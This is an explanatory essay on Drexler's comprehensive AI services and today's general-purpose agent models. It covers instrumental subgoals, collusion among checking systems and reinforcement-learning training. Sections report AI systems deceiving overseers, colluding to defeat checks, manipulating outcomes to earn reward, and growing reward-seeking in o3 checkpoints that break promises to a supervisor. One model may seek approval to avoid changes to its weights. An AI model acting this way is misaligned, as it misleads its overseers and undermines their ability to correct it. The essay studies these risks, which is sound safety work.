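# General-purpose agent models versus specialized narrow services

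## What an AI service is and what a general-purpose agent model is

An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Machine translation is the standard example. The system takes a text in one language, produces a version in another, and then stops. A general-purpose agent model is a single trained model that carries out multi-step tasks in many fields by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a desktop computer. The same model can repair a company's software, search the web for a market study and then fill in a spreadsheet.

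K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, developed the idea of AI services in the late 2010s. Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI at that time imagined a single, very capable agent with its own goals, which Drexler thought AI developers were not building. General-purpose agent models came later and are now the leading products of the largest AI companies.

### Comprehensive AI services

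*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes what Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, in which general intelligence is a property of a large and growing collection of services, and no single service needs to have it. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published the report in January 2019, though Drexler had been sharing the text since December 2016. A month after publication, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that was trained only to predict the next word of web text but could also translate, summarise and answer questions to some extent. CAIS therefore dates from about the end of the period when most AI systems in use did one job each. Drexler's own examples of deployed AI were translation, image recognition, speech recognition and internet search.

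Drexler's argument begins with the research and development that produces AI systems. This work consists of tasks such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, none of which requires competence at everything. If AI will eventually be able to automate any task that humans perform, as people who worry about superintelligence generally assume, then it will also automate the tasks that make up AI research, piece by piece, and progress will speed up. Drexler could already point to reinforcement learning systems that designed neural networks better than human designers did. The resulting loop, in which AI improves AI, operates through the methods and tools of a whole industry and does not require a machine that rewrites itself.

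Such an industry could also offer a service that develops new services. Drexler's list of the work involved includes interpreting a client's request, asking for clarification, suggesting an implementation, building and testing it, and monitoring the result in use. If no existing service can do a job, other services can build one that does, so a collection of bounded systems could come to cover nearly any task. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that shares its title with the report, Drexler (2018) said that the "comprehensive" in CAIS serves the same function as the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

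CAIS includes agents as one kind of product among others. In the talk, Drexler offered a working definition of an agent as a system that is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some planning, and interacts with the world. Self-driving cars meet this definition, and he was content to call them services as well, because their tasks and goals are bounded. He considered the self-transforming general agent of the older literature unnecessary. Services could provide whatever such an agent might, he argued, so developers would have little reason to build one. Drexler meant this both as a forecast about incentives and as advice on how to build AI safely.

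A service can do a narrow task and still hold a great deal of knowledge. Drexler wanted translation systems to draw on history, psychology and chemistry, since knowing some chemistry helps a system translate chemistry books. He still regarded such a system as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another, not as an agent. Separating breadth into knowledge, skills and access (the files, accounts, networks and machines a system can reach) makes the distinction clearer. Drexler's translator has extensive knowledge, one skill, and access only to the text it receives.

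### How developers train a model

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions, classifications or text. Nearly all leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. People do not write the resulting behaviour by hand, and they mostly cannot work it out by inspecting the weights.

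The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that draws on more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build a general-purpose model. The first stage, pretraining, uses the most computing power. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet, and a language model practises predicting what comes next in a text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of information but mainly continues whatever text it receives.

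Fine-tuning then trains the base model further by having it imitate a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. A developer can train it on a large collection of radiological images to make it good at reading X-rays, or on sample conversations with helpful answers to make it an assistant.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own output instead of copying an example. The training process scores the output and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Sometimes the score comes from human preferences between answers. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. In agentic reinforcement learning, developers score a long series of actions by its outcome. For example, the model might open files, run a command, get an error message, try something different,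 and receive a reward only if the software works at the end. This is the main way current models learn goal pursuit, which means choosing and revising actions over many steps to reach an outcome, including finding ways around obstacles.

Drexler had no objection to reinforcement learning. When an audience member asked in 2018 whether CAIS was compatible with training systems end to end in this way, he said yes, because reinforcement learning is a technique for producing systems that provide some service. But he warned that a reinforcement learner could lead to nasty scenarios if it aimed to maximise money, had open-ended read and write access to the internet, and operated without checks. So on his view the training method does not settle whether a product is safe, which also depends greatly on what developers reward and what the system can access.

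Drexler also insisted on separating learning from competence. People call children intelligent for their ability to learn and experts intelligent for their ability to perform, and an expert who stopped learning could still solve hard problems. The two are more clearly separated in AI development than in human life, because a model's weights change during training and then usually stay fixed while customers use it, until the developer ships an update. He saw a safety benefit in this, because developers can test a stable product at length before they release it.

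### Models, components and systems

A model on its own only maps an input to an output. People use systems, which combine one or more models with other parts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's 2025 products, where GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and connections to other applications. Below, "component" means one trained model inside a larger system that may also include tools, other models and ordinary software.

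The software that turns a model into an agent is called scaffolding, and its core is a simple loop. The software gives the model a task description and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to use one of them, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats, perhaps thousands of times, until the model's output marks the task as finished or the software reaches a limit on steps, time or money. Without the loop, the same model answers one question at a time.

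Because a model and a system are different things, a product can be a narrow system built on a general model. A retailer's customer service chatbot may answer only questions about parcels and refunds, yet run on another company's general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues mention this as an ordinary way to deploy such AI. The underlying model can also write software and explain organic chemistry. These are off-task skills, meaning abilities that a component has but does not need for its assigned task.

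One model can underlie several products that a buyer might take for different AIs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes a single model released in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 went on general sale with safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Claude Mythos 5.1 went to vetted users with looser safeguards. The same model also powers Claude Security, a specialised product for business customers.

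Conversely, a product with one name can contain several models. Anthropic explains on its page for the successor version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that its safeguards send many queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models to answer.

A parcel chatbot that runs on a general-purpose model still counts as an AI service, because it delivers a bounded result in bounded time. Drexler framed services by their function and deliberately left the implementation open. The designer starts from a wanted behaviour and asks what could produce it. The definition does not require a specialised component, though it was natural to picture one in 2019, given the translation systems of the day. LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the debate about CAIS, defines an AI service by the same three bounds and contrasts it with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over unlimited time. That contrast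 concerns tasks and goals, and it also leaves open what else the component inside the service can do.

### General-purpose agent models

Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks, rather than specialising in a single function or domain. Narrow AI does one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results, classifying animal species or playing chess. They separately define an AI agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. Their examples of such interaction are creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents.

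Generality and agency are separate properties. A self-driving car pursues a goal over many steps but in a single field, while a chatbot that only answers questions covers many fields but pursues no goal beyond a single reply. A general-purpose agent model has both properties. The *International AI Safety Report* defines an agent as a system, so by that definition a model becomes an agent only when scaffolding runs it. It still makes sense to focus on the model, because developers now train models to work within such scaffolding. The tendency to try another approach after an error is then in the model's weights, along with its knowledge of fields such as chemistry and accounting, and carries over into any product built on the model.

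Claude Fable 5.2 is a current example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced it on November 9, 2026. Before release, by the company's account, the model settled two unsolved questions about black holes, produced complete designs for three electronic devices that work, and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours. The uses that Anthropic lists for customers are no less mixed:

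- software engineering on large, loosely defined problems that take days;
- leading teams of subagents, which are further AI agents that take on parts of a job, in numbers that can exceed a thousand;
- scientific research, data analysis and machine learning experiments;
- quantitative finance;
- the design of hardware components, 3D worlds and animations.

A general-purpose model can still be much better at some tasks than others. In published results, Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, and 82.1% on WANDR, a test of searching the web. It scores 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics simulation, up from 27.6% for the previous version. It completes 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects.

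OpenAI takes the same approach as Anthropic. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents one frontier model, Astra, for professional documents, coding and computer use. OpenAI offers it through an office product, a coding product and an interface for outside developers.

Drexler had doubts about anything of this kind. In the 2018 talk he imagined a single reinforcement learner meant to learn organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots. He asked what its reward function could be, and why anyone would think of all that as one task. He saw many tasks, which could be construed as services. He was right that there are many tasks, and developers do reward them separately, but they have found that many separate rewards can train the same set of weights. CAIS gave little attention to the possibility that distinct tasks could share a single component.

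### The question

Drexler expected specialization to bring safety because each service would have a bounded task, lack skills it did not need, work with limited information and access, and operate among diverse components that could check one another. A general-purpose agent model combines broad ability and trained goal pursuit in one component, and companies then put copies of it in thousands of products, including narrow ones. Whether this removes the safety Drexler expected depends partly on where that safety came from. If it came from the bounds on the task, a general model with a narrow job might keep most of it. But if it came from what the component could not do, a narrow job description restores little of it by itself, and it matters how much developers can remove from the model or keep out of its reach.

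## Why specialization was expected to make AI safe

Drexler recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked in conversation around 1990 that a small goal can lead to a very large subgoal. A machine built to play the best possible game of chess would play better with more computing power, so it might try to convert every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that many different final goals lead to the same instrumental subgoals, which are aims that help an agent achieve nearly any other goal. He discussed five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A very capable agent that pursued these subgoals could end up competing with people for control of the world, even if its makers had only asked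 it to play chess well.

Drexler meant CAIS as a way around this problem. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a January 2019 LessWrong summary of Drexler's report that a service optimises for a bounded task, so it will not run a long-term planning process and will have none of the usual instrumental subgoals. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes services that can be very competent together, although each has limited resources and optimises only a short-term goal. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Book Review* (2019) that a superintelligent Google Translate might handle multilingual puns with ease but would still be a translation app, with no wish to take over the world or even to get better at translating.

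All three versions rely mainly on the task being bounded. Drexler also gave three other reasons (absent skills, limited information and access, and diverse components), which are spread across the separate documents that make up his report. Each of the four reasons depends on its own assumptions about how developers train AI, so one can be wrong without undermining the others.

### Bounded tasks

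The argument about bounded tasks has four steps:

1. Instrumental subgoals help only with goals of wide scope and long duration.
2. Practical tasks have limited scope and duration, or people can define them so that they do.
3. Intelligence of any level can serve a task of this kind.
4. So a system that performs such a task, however intelligent, gains nothing by pursuing instrumental subgoals.

Bostrom had claimed only that a wide range of final goals lead to these subgoals, and his discussion assumed that the goals concern the future. Drexler thought people often overlooked this limit. Google's translation system, for example, has no goal beyond translating the current sentence. Acquiring more computers for next year would be wasted effort because they would not improve that translation.

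The claim that great intelligence can serve a small task also comes from Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis can sound like a warning because it allows a highly intelligent machine to have a terrible goal, but Drexler pointed out that it equally allows a modest one.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that practical tasks are bounded. Drexler defended this claim by pointing out that all the work of providing services, including developing new ones, divides into separate tasks, and that customers need each task finished without undue cost or delay. He found it hard to name a bounded human goal that some other arrangement would serve more easily.

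Drexler conceded that something like Bostrom's subgoals appears in the economy as a whole. Competition improves technology, software survives by being useful, and AI systems gain resources by providing services, or through theft and fraud. He called these tendencies tropisms, a biological term for responses such as a plant's growth towards light. He thought attributing a will to them was no more accurate than attributing one to an ecosystem.

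Everitt and colleagues drew the same picture as a causal influence diagram, which shows what a system decides (squares), what quantities it acts to increase (diamonds) and what it can observe. Arrows show what influences what. In their diagram of CAIS, each service has its own square and diamond, and the output of one service can feed into another. They remarked that the overall system can be seen as a collection of agents but does not fit naturally into a view built around them.

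The argument assumes that training produces a system whose behaviour is as limited as its task. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) described Drexler's services as myopic, meaning they focus on performance in the current episode (one complete attempt at a task) rather than the whole future. If episodes are short and only results within them earn reward, training does not directly encourage planning for what comes afterwards. Drexler also held that reward is a signal for adjusting a system, not something the trained system seeks. This distinction matters more as tasks get longer.

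Shah's summary included an exception: a service might still adopt an instrumental subgoal if it helps with the task before the time limit. For some imagined services, this exception would allow many such subgoals. One of Alexander's examples is a service that runs presidential campaigns, for which money, influence and freedom from interference are all useful before election day. A deadline gives little protection if the task involves wide-ranging action in the world, which is why Drexler asked for limits on scope as well as duration.

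A system that gives only a single short answer can still have a bad incentive if that answer can influence the events that determine its reward. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that predicts share prices and is rewarded for accuracy. It may predict that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If people trust the prediction enough, the company goes bankrupt, the prediction comes true and the system gets full reward. A translation system that learns from finished pairs of texts has no such incentive, because its output cannot change the correct answer.

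Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, raised the case of services that make plans. A service asked for a plan to cure cancer would stop once it had produced one, but the plan could involve deceiving anyone who might interfere, or even causing human extinction. Shah granted that the instrumental subgoals would then be in the plan instead of the service. He expected them to be easier to deal with there, partly because people can inspect a plan, though he admitted that he could not really say why. Drexler's remedy was to avoid assigning such a broad task. In his account of automated biomedical research, diverse systems carry out many separate research tasks, and people oversee them with the help of AI tools.

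Something then has to coordinate all those tasks, and Ngo doubted that the coordinator could be bounded. An overseer that allocates other services on a large scale would need superhuman planning ability and broad knowledge of the world. It would probably also need episodes of unlimited length to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it were goal-oriented, it could use the other services to fulfil its goals. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case the real disagreement is whether a divided system can compete with an undivided one. He feared that it could not, arguing that powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into anything as good as a unified agent.

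### Absent off-task skills

Drexler expected that optimising an AI system for one task would make it worse at others, and he therefore disputed the common view that stronger optimisation makes AI more dangerous. He compared AI systems to vehicles, which become less suited to other purposes when engineers optimise them for one. A race car, for example, cannot carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a car.

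Specialization was expected to limit a system's abilities because each skill can add to its cost by taking up training time, space in the model and computation whenever the model runs. Drexler gave no formula, but a simple one captures the reasoning. Suppose developers choose the design with the highest value of V − λC, where V is the value of the system's performance on its task, C is the cost of building and running it, and λ is the weight they put on cost. A skill that raises V by ΔV and C by ΔC is worth keeping only if ΔV is greater than λΔC. For a skill that the task does not need, ΔV is zero, so any added cost is a reason to drop it. Drexler noted that the weight on computing costs need not follow market prices, so developers can set λ higher to remove unwanted abilities from a system.

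Pressure to save resources also helps when a task definition has a loophole, because exploiting the loophole through an elaborate plan would take resources to model the world and search for the plan. Drexler wrote that optimised components in AI development "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". He said the objective must be bounded in space, time and scope, and must penalise both resource use and unintended effects on people. He did not claim that strong optimisation of an open-ended objective would be safe.

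This protection works only if an extra skill is more of a burden than a benefit, and if developers apply the pressure to each component separately, for one job. These conditions are more likely to hold for vehicles than for neural networks. Seats and luggage space make a race car heavier, but two skills in a network may share much of the same machinery, in which case ΔC is close to zero. If practice at one skill also improves the other, ΔV is above zero, and the pressure that was expected to remove the skill preserves it. The balance also changes when a developer sells one model to many kinds of customer, because an accountant may pay for a skill that a translator doesn't need.

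Ngo made part of this objection in 2019. He observed that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if many services turn out to need similar faculties, merging them into one system would probably be more efficient. A system that could learn new tasks as quickly as people do would also avoid retraining. Shah drew a similar lesson from computer vision and language processing, where systems trained as a whole had done better than structured ones. He expected services to come first and integrated systems to replace them gradually, once developers had enough computing power, data and model capacity. Drexler forecast that reinforcement learning would mostly yield focused systems.

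After further discussion with Drexler, Shah distinguished whether systems will be modular from whether they will pursue long-term goals. He thought it reasonable to expect that even opaque, integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and would not search widely for long-term plans. He still worried about inner optimizers, trained models that themselves search for ways to reach an objective. That objective may differ from the one developers trained them for. He also thought that Drexler had not fully answered the concern about systems that learn or plan while in use. A model with fixed weights can still plan if it has an external memory.

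### Limited information and access

Drexler thought neural networks might remain opaque, so he looked for limits that do not depend on understanding a model's weights. Developers can control what a system receives more easily than they can read what happens inside it. Information missing from all of a system's inputs, in training and in use, will also be missing from its outputs, unless the system can infer it. Inference has limits, since no system could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language.

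The limit also holds across a chain of components. A component cannot pass on what it does not have, even if the components exchange messages in a code nobody can read. Drexler considered this limit fundamental and held that it applies at any level of intelligence and on any hardware.

Developers can control memory in the same way. They can restore a system to an earlier state after each job, so that it retains nothing for the next. They can also give a system access to an efficient external tool during training, so that it has little need to develop the same ability internally. Its calls to the tool are visible. Drexler imagined a system that organises food production. Calls to services for preparing and delivering food would be unremarkable, but a call to a service that could help synthesise neurotoxins for delivery in food might trigger a warning.

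This protection depends on developers knowing what information they have given the system, and on the system being unable to fetch the rest. A model trained on much of the internet may already have absorbed the information that a later restriction is meant to withhold. If it can browse the web while it works, restricting what people give it does little. With write access, it can also change things. In the report, Drexler warned that a money-maximising system with open internet access could bet on a fall in share prices and then cause one by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

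Withholding information that could help with misconduct may also make a system worse at its job, since the same information may be useful for the work. A developer under competitive pressure therefore has a reason to relax the limit, and protection then depends on how narrowly the system can act on what it knows.

### Diverse components that check one another

Drexler's remaining protection is meant to work even when nobody trusts the components. He was thinking of superintelligent question-answering systems, often called oracles, which people might want to use to work on AI safety itself. A familiar objection was that an oracle might give deceptive answers to pursue a goal of its own, and that having other oracles check the answers would not help because they would collude. Drexler thought designers could readily prevent collusion. He listed five conditions that make it easier, five contrasting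 conditions that disrupt it, and five design choices that produce the disruptive conditions.

| Favours collusion | Disrupts collusion | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Several different systems propose competing answers |
| Collusion works even if some actors defect | Collusion fails unless every actor joins in | Diverse critics examine each answer, and any one of them can expose a deception |
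| Similar actors, for example with shared histories and objectives | Actors with different histories or opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have independent and adversarial objectives |
| Repeated decisions that every actor can observe | Single decisions, most of which other actors cannot observe | Fixed systems work on each problem with no memory of earlier ones |
| All the actors know that these circumstances hold | Actors lack shared knowledge of much that matters to their strategy | Each system receives information for its own task and little about the general situation |

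Most of the design choices are good practice. Teams that develop complex systems already compare rival proposals, send them out for independent review and appoint a "red team" to attack them. Drexler argued that adding more untrusted components can make the whole system safer if the architecture is right.

Drexler also addressed a worst-case scenario familiar in the field, in which a superintelligent system, even in near isolation, infers that others like it exist, and they all choose to collude because they reason about decisions in the same way. He replied that systems with such powers of inference would also infer the existence of systems unlike themselves, including adversarial judges and competitors, and would recognise that deception was risky or infeasible. He agreed with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the case for robust collusion depended on many unstated assumptions.

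The reply works only if the other systems are different. Drexler recognized the problem, since AGI theorists had argued that shared knowledge and objectives would make several agents effectively equivalent and undercut any check that relied on their independence. If a developer runs many copies of one model and assigns some of them to be critics, the critics have the same training history as the copies they check. Long projects also weaken the protection. Components that work together for weeks and can read one another's records make repeated, observable decisions, which is one of the conditions that favour collusion.

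Checks can also fail without collusion. A proposer and a critic that learned from the same data may miss the same faults, so the critic may pass the proposer's bad answers. Drexler's table of conditions concerns deception, but diversity matters just as much for catching unintended errors.

### Machine translation and the breadth of knowledge

Drexler's translator, which knows history and chemistry but only translates text, shows how the protections can substitute for one another. In earlier work he had discussed tightly limiting AI systems' knowledge to restrict what they can do. By 2019 he accepted that some tasks need broad, integrated knowledge of the human world, and for these he relied on task-focused training instead.

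Drexler based the case on translation systems that Google had recently built. In experiments, the company trained one on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and its translations approached the quality of an average human translator's. With little modification, a single model of the same design learned to translate between 12 language pairs. Researchers found that sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns of numbers inside the network, whatever the language, so the model seemed to represent meaning largely independently of any one language. He expected competition to push such systems towards still broader knowledge.

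The systems' only task was translation. The training data, the objective and the limits on resources defined that task implicitly, so nobody had to write a formal definition of translation to keep the systems to it.

Drexler never required narrow knowledge, so he is not refuted by current models knowing about nearly everything. A critic has to show something further, for instance that the tasks are no longer bounded, or that the knowledge now comes with skills and access that the task does not need. Drexler thought broad understanding was harmless in itself in a translator, but could create enormous risks in an autonomous corporation that maximises profit without constraint. He left open how many tasks resemble translation, though he suggested that broad knowledge would also be harmless in itself when applied to driving cars or engineering a city's transport system.

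The translation results give less support to his argument about cost. Google's 12-pair model had 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, chiefly its weights), no more than the model for a single pair, and it performed reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Later and much larger multilingual models improved on the earlier single-model results. Each language pair is an additional skill, so the 12-pair model gained skills without needing to be larger. Those skills were closely related, and the result is not evidence about adding a very different skill, such as driving. It does show that an extra skill can require very little increase in model size, as Drexler's own evidence already suggested in 2019.

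Drexler also acknowledged that the lines between specialists might be blurred. Google had built a translation network as a "mixture of experts", in which different parts become highly specialised, and had scaled it to 137 billion parameters. Drexler imagined extending this to experts in chemistry, history and mathematics. But a module that translates chemistry textbooks would benefit from what other modules had learned from mathematics texts, and one for the history of chemistry would benefit from both chemistry and general history. He concluded that the best partition would be soft, and that developers would choose it for efficiency and effectiveness, not to restrict what any part could do. This is a substantial concession, because developers who draw a boundary to improve performance have no particular reason to make sure that it keeps anything out.

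### Drexler's reservations

Drexler titled one section of the report "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Some of these risks come from people with access to advanced services, who could use them to do harm or to build the kind of general, self-modifying agent that CAIS was supposed to make unnecessary. He thought someone probably would build such an agent unless others actively prevented it, and he hoped advanced services would by then be available to help contain it.

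Other risks come from services that do exactly what their developers intended. Developers already used AI to make games more addictive and to tune messages for appeal regardless of truth. Drexler also mentioned XiaoIce, a chatbot trained in part to engage people in supportive emotional relationships and keep conversations going as long as possible, which he noted it did very well. Such a product can harm people without any off-task skill, hidden plan or forbidden information, so the four protections do little to prevent that harm.

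Drexler was also unsure how firmly anyone could separate services from agents. Bounded services can interact, and a group of them might develop risky, agent-like behaviour that no one designed. He saw no sharp boundary between agents and non-agents, or between safe services and unsafe AGI. He thought CAIS would mitigate the problem of controlling AGI but not solve it, and he did not claim that any particular control measure would be necessary or sufficient. He recommended studying both how to build stable, transparent services and how agent-like behaviour might emerge from them. He thought it would be particularly difficult to deal with the possibility that people would deliberately build highly adaptive agents to pursue open-ended goals in the world, such as making money.

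## How reinforcement learning trains a model to pursue goals

Developers train a general-purpose agent model by rewarding it for finishing a series of bounded tasks. This looks more modest than building an agent to pursue open-ended goals, which Drexler feared people would do. What the model learns depends on which of its actions the rewards reinforce.

### One round of training

Early reinforcement learning for language models scored single replies. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a degenerate, one-step decision problem. In agentic reinforcement learning, an episode has many steps, and at each step the model sees only part of its environment, such as the files it has opened so far. It can write text, which doesn't affect the environment, or take actions, which fetch information or change the environment. The developer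 can reward only the finished task or add smaller rewards for progress.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Universe RL*, used this method to train gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to fix bugs in real software. One round of training on a bug works as follows:

1. The training software sets up eight isolated copies of the faulty code and gives the model the bug report in each.
2. The model works through the usual scaffolding loop, writing some reasoning and a command at each step, until it finishes. A command line is its only tool.
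3. A hidden set of tests runs on the edited code. The run earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.
4. The training algorithm compares the eight rewards and adjusts the model's weights.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, give the standard notation. A complete run, or trajectory, is a sequence of states, actions and rewards:

τ = (s₁, a₁, r₁), (s₂, a₂, r₂), …, (s_T, a_T, r_T)

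Here s_t is the model's input at step t, a_t is its output, and r_t is the reward at that step. The total reward R(τ) is the sum of the r_t. If the only check comes at the end, every r_t before the last is zero.

The algorithm then needs to know whether a run went better or worse than usual. A popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each run with the others on the same task. The advantage of run i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

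Aᵢ = (R(τᵢ) − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose four runs earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful run gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failed run gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO limits how far one update can usefully shift an action's probability and penalises the model for moving far from a reference copy.

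Every action in a run gets the same advantage. If the model read an irrelevant file, hit an error, found a way around it and then fixed the bug in the successful run, all four steps get +1.73. A sensible step in a failed run gets −0.58. These errors in credit average out over many runs, because useful steps appear more often in successful ones. But the algorithm has no information about why a run succeeded, so it reinforces any method that passes the check, including one the developer would have forbidden.

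The formula also gives extra weight to rare successes. If a fraction p of the runs succeed, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is +2.65 when one run in eight succeeds and only +0.38 when seven do. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, the runs score the same and the model learns nothing from that task. Training therefore most strongly reinforces runs that succeed where most fail, and these are the runs most likely to have succeeded because of unusual effort or an unusual workaround.

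Luo and colleagues used the same training set-up for three kinds of task and changed only the task descriptions, tools and checks. The table gives success rates and the model's average output length in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Task | Success rate, start to end | Average length, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | 0.11 to 0.43 | 13,000 to 33,000 tokens |
| Researching hard questions on the web | 0.22 to 0.52 | under 3,000 to about 40,000 tokens |
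| Using shopping, finance and other applications | 0.48 to 0.55 | 1,000 to over 5,000 tokens |

The reward depended only on the result, but the runs still grew longer as the model learned to investigate before editing and to read more pages before answering. Length is a rough sign of persistence, since a model can also ramble, but here it rose along with success.

### Four senses of having a goal

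People who say that a trained model "has goals" may mean any of four things:

- **A stated goal** is an instruction in the prompt, such as "make this page load faster". A new prompt can replace it.
- **Persistence** is the habit of working towards whatever goal the prompt states, through errors and setbacks.
- **A lasting goal** is an aim that the model brings to every task, whatever the prompt contains.
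- **Reward-seeking** means acting on beliefs about what the grader, the process that scores the model's output, will reward.

Agentic reinforcement learning selects directly for persistence. Because the stated goal changes from task to task, training reinforces habits that are useful in every task rather than the pursuit of any particular stated goal. These habits are reading the task, working out what would count as finishing it, and continuing until it is finished.

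The training does not select directly for a lasting goal, because nothing that happens after the final step T can earn reward. It also does not reliably remove such a goal, because a model that has one and completes its tasks just as well gets the same scores as a model without one.

A reward-seeking model aims for the grader's approval instead of aiming to do the task. Both aims lead to the same behaviour when the grader is accurate, so training doesn't favour either. But the reward-seeking model scores higher where the grader makes mistakes, so training favours reward-seeking to the extent that graders are flawed and the model can anticipate the flaws.

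### Whether a trained model values reward

Drexler thought that discussions of AI safety often confused reinforcement learning systems with reward-seeking agents. He separated three levels with different functions: the developers, the learning system they build, and the agent that the learning system produces. The learning system runs agents, records the results and computes improvements. It assigns rewards but does not benefit from them, and running an agent only uses training resources. It can also produce a network design instead of an agent.

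Rewards, he wrote, "are not sources of value for agents". When DeepMind trained agents to play several Atari games, for example, researchers had to keep adjusting the scores so that each game gave a useful learning signal, and could not add them up as if they measured one good thing. Learning systems also pool experience from many copies of an agent, so no copy learns only from its own rewards. Some of the pooled actions improve learning but lower the reward of the copy that took them.

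GRPO supports his view. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the advantages unchanged, and the same reward of 1 can lead to a large or small update depending on how the other runs went. The update rule uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, and the number never needs to appear in the model's input.

The trained system may still have aims, however. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right. During training this looked like coin collecting, and the difference showed only when conditions changed. The agent had acquired an aim that was neither the reward nor what the developers intended. If reward does not become the system's goal, developers cannot infer the goal from the reward function alone, so Drexler's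 distinction is less comforting than it first appears.

The same researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, also found that reward-seeking itself can grow during training. They studied checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run meant to improve capabilities, without safety training. They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other reversed the two preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

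The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The two copies differed only in the documents, so the gap measures how much beliefs about the grader changed the behaviour. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average influence of the grader's preferences also rose during training, while the relative influence of users and developers changed comparatively little.

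This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations and the percentages are not rates for the finished o3. Drexler claimed only that reinforcement learning systems are not, in general, equivalent to reward-seeking agents. That is still true, but it is no longer reassuring about what such systems produce.

The test cannot determine why a model behaves this way. The model might treat the grader's approval as an end in itself, or seek approval to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding changes to its weights. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish the two, because under supervision both kinds of model do what they believe the grader rewards. Their behaviour would diverge once supervision stopped. A model with another objective would have no reason to keep satisfying graders, while the behaviour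 of a model that had only ever tracked approval is hard to predict.

### Measurements of goal-directedness

Persistence is easier to measure than a hidden aim, provided the measure separates effort from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score, GD, compares a model's actual performance with what its abilities would allow:

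GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (potential performance − random performance)

Suppose random stacking produces a tower 15 cm high, a model's skills would allow 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17.1 cm. Its score is (17.1 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.7. A weak model that builds the tallest tower its skills allow scores 1, even if that tower is short.

The researchers estimated potential performance by testing each skill separately, such as judging a block's height from noisy measurements, and then simulating how a model would perform on a larger task if it used all its skills fully. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks, even with no more than five blocks to stack. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the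 whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but continued without taking more.

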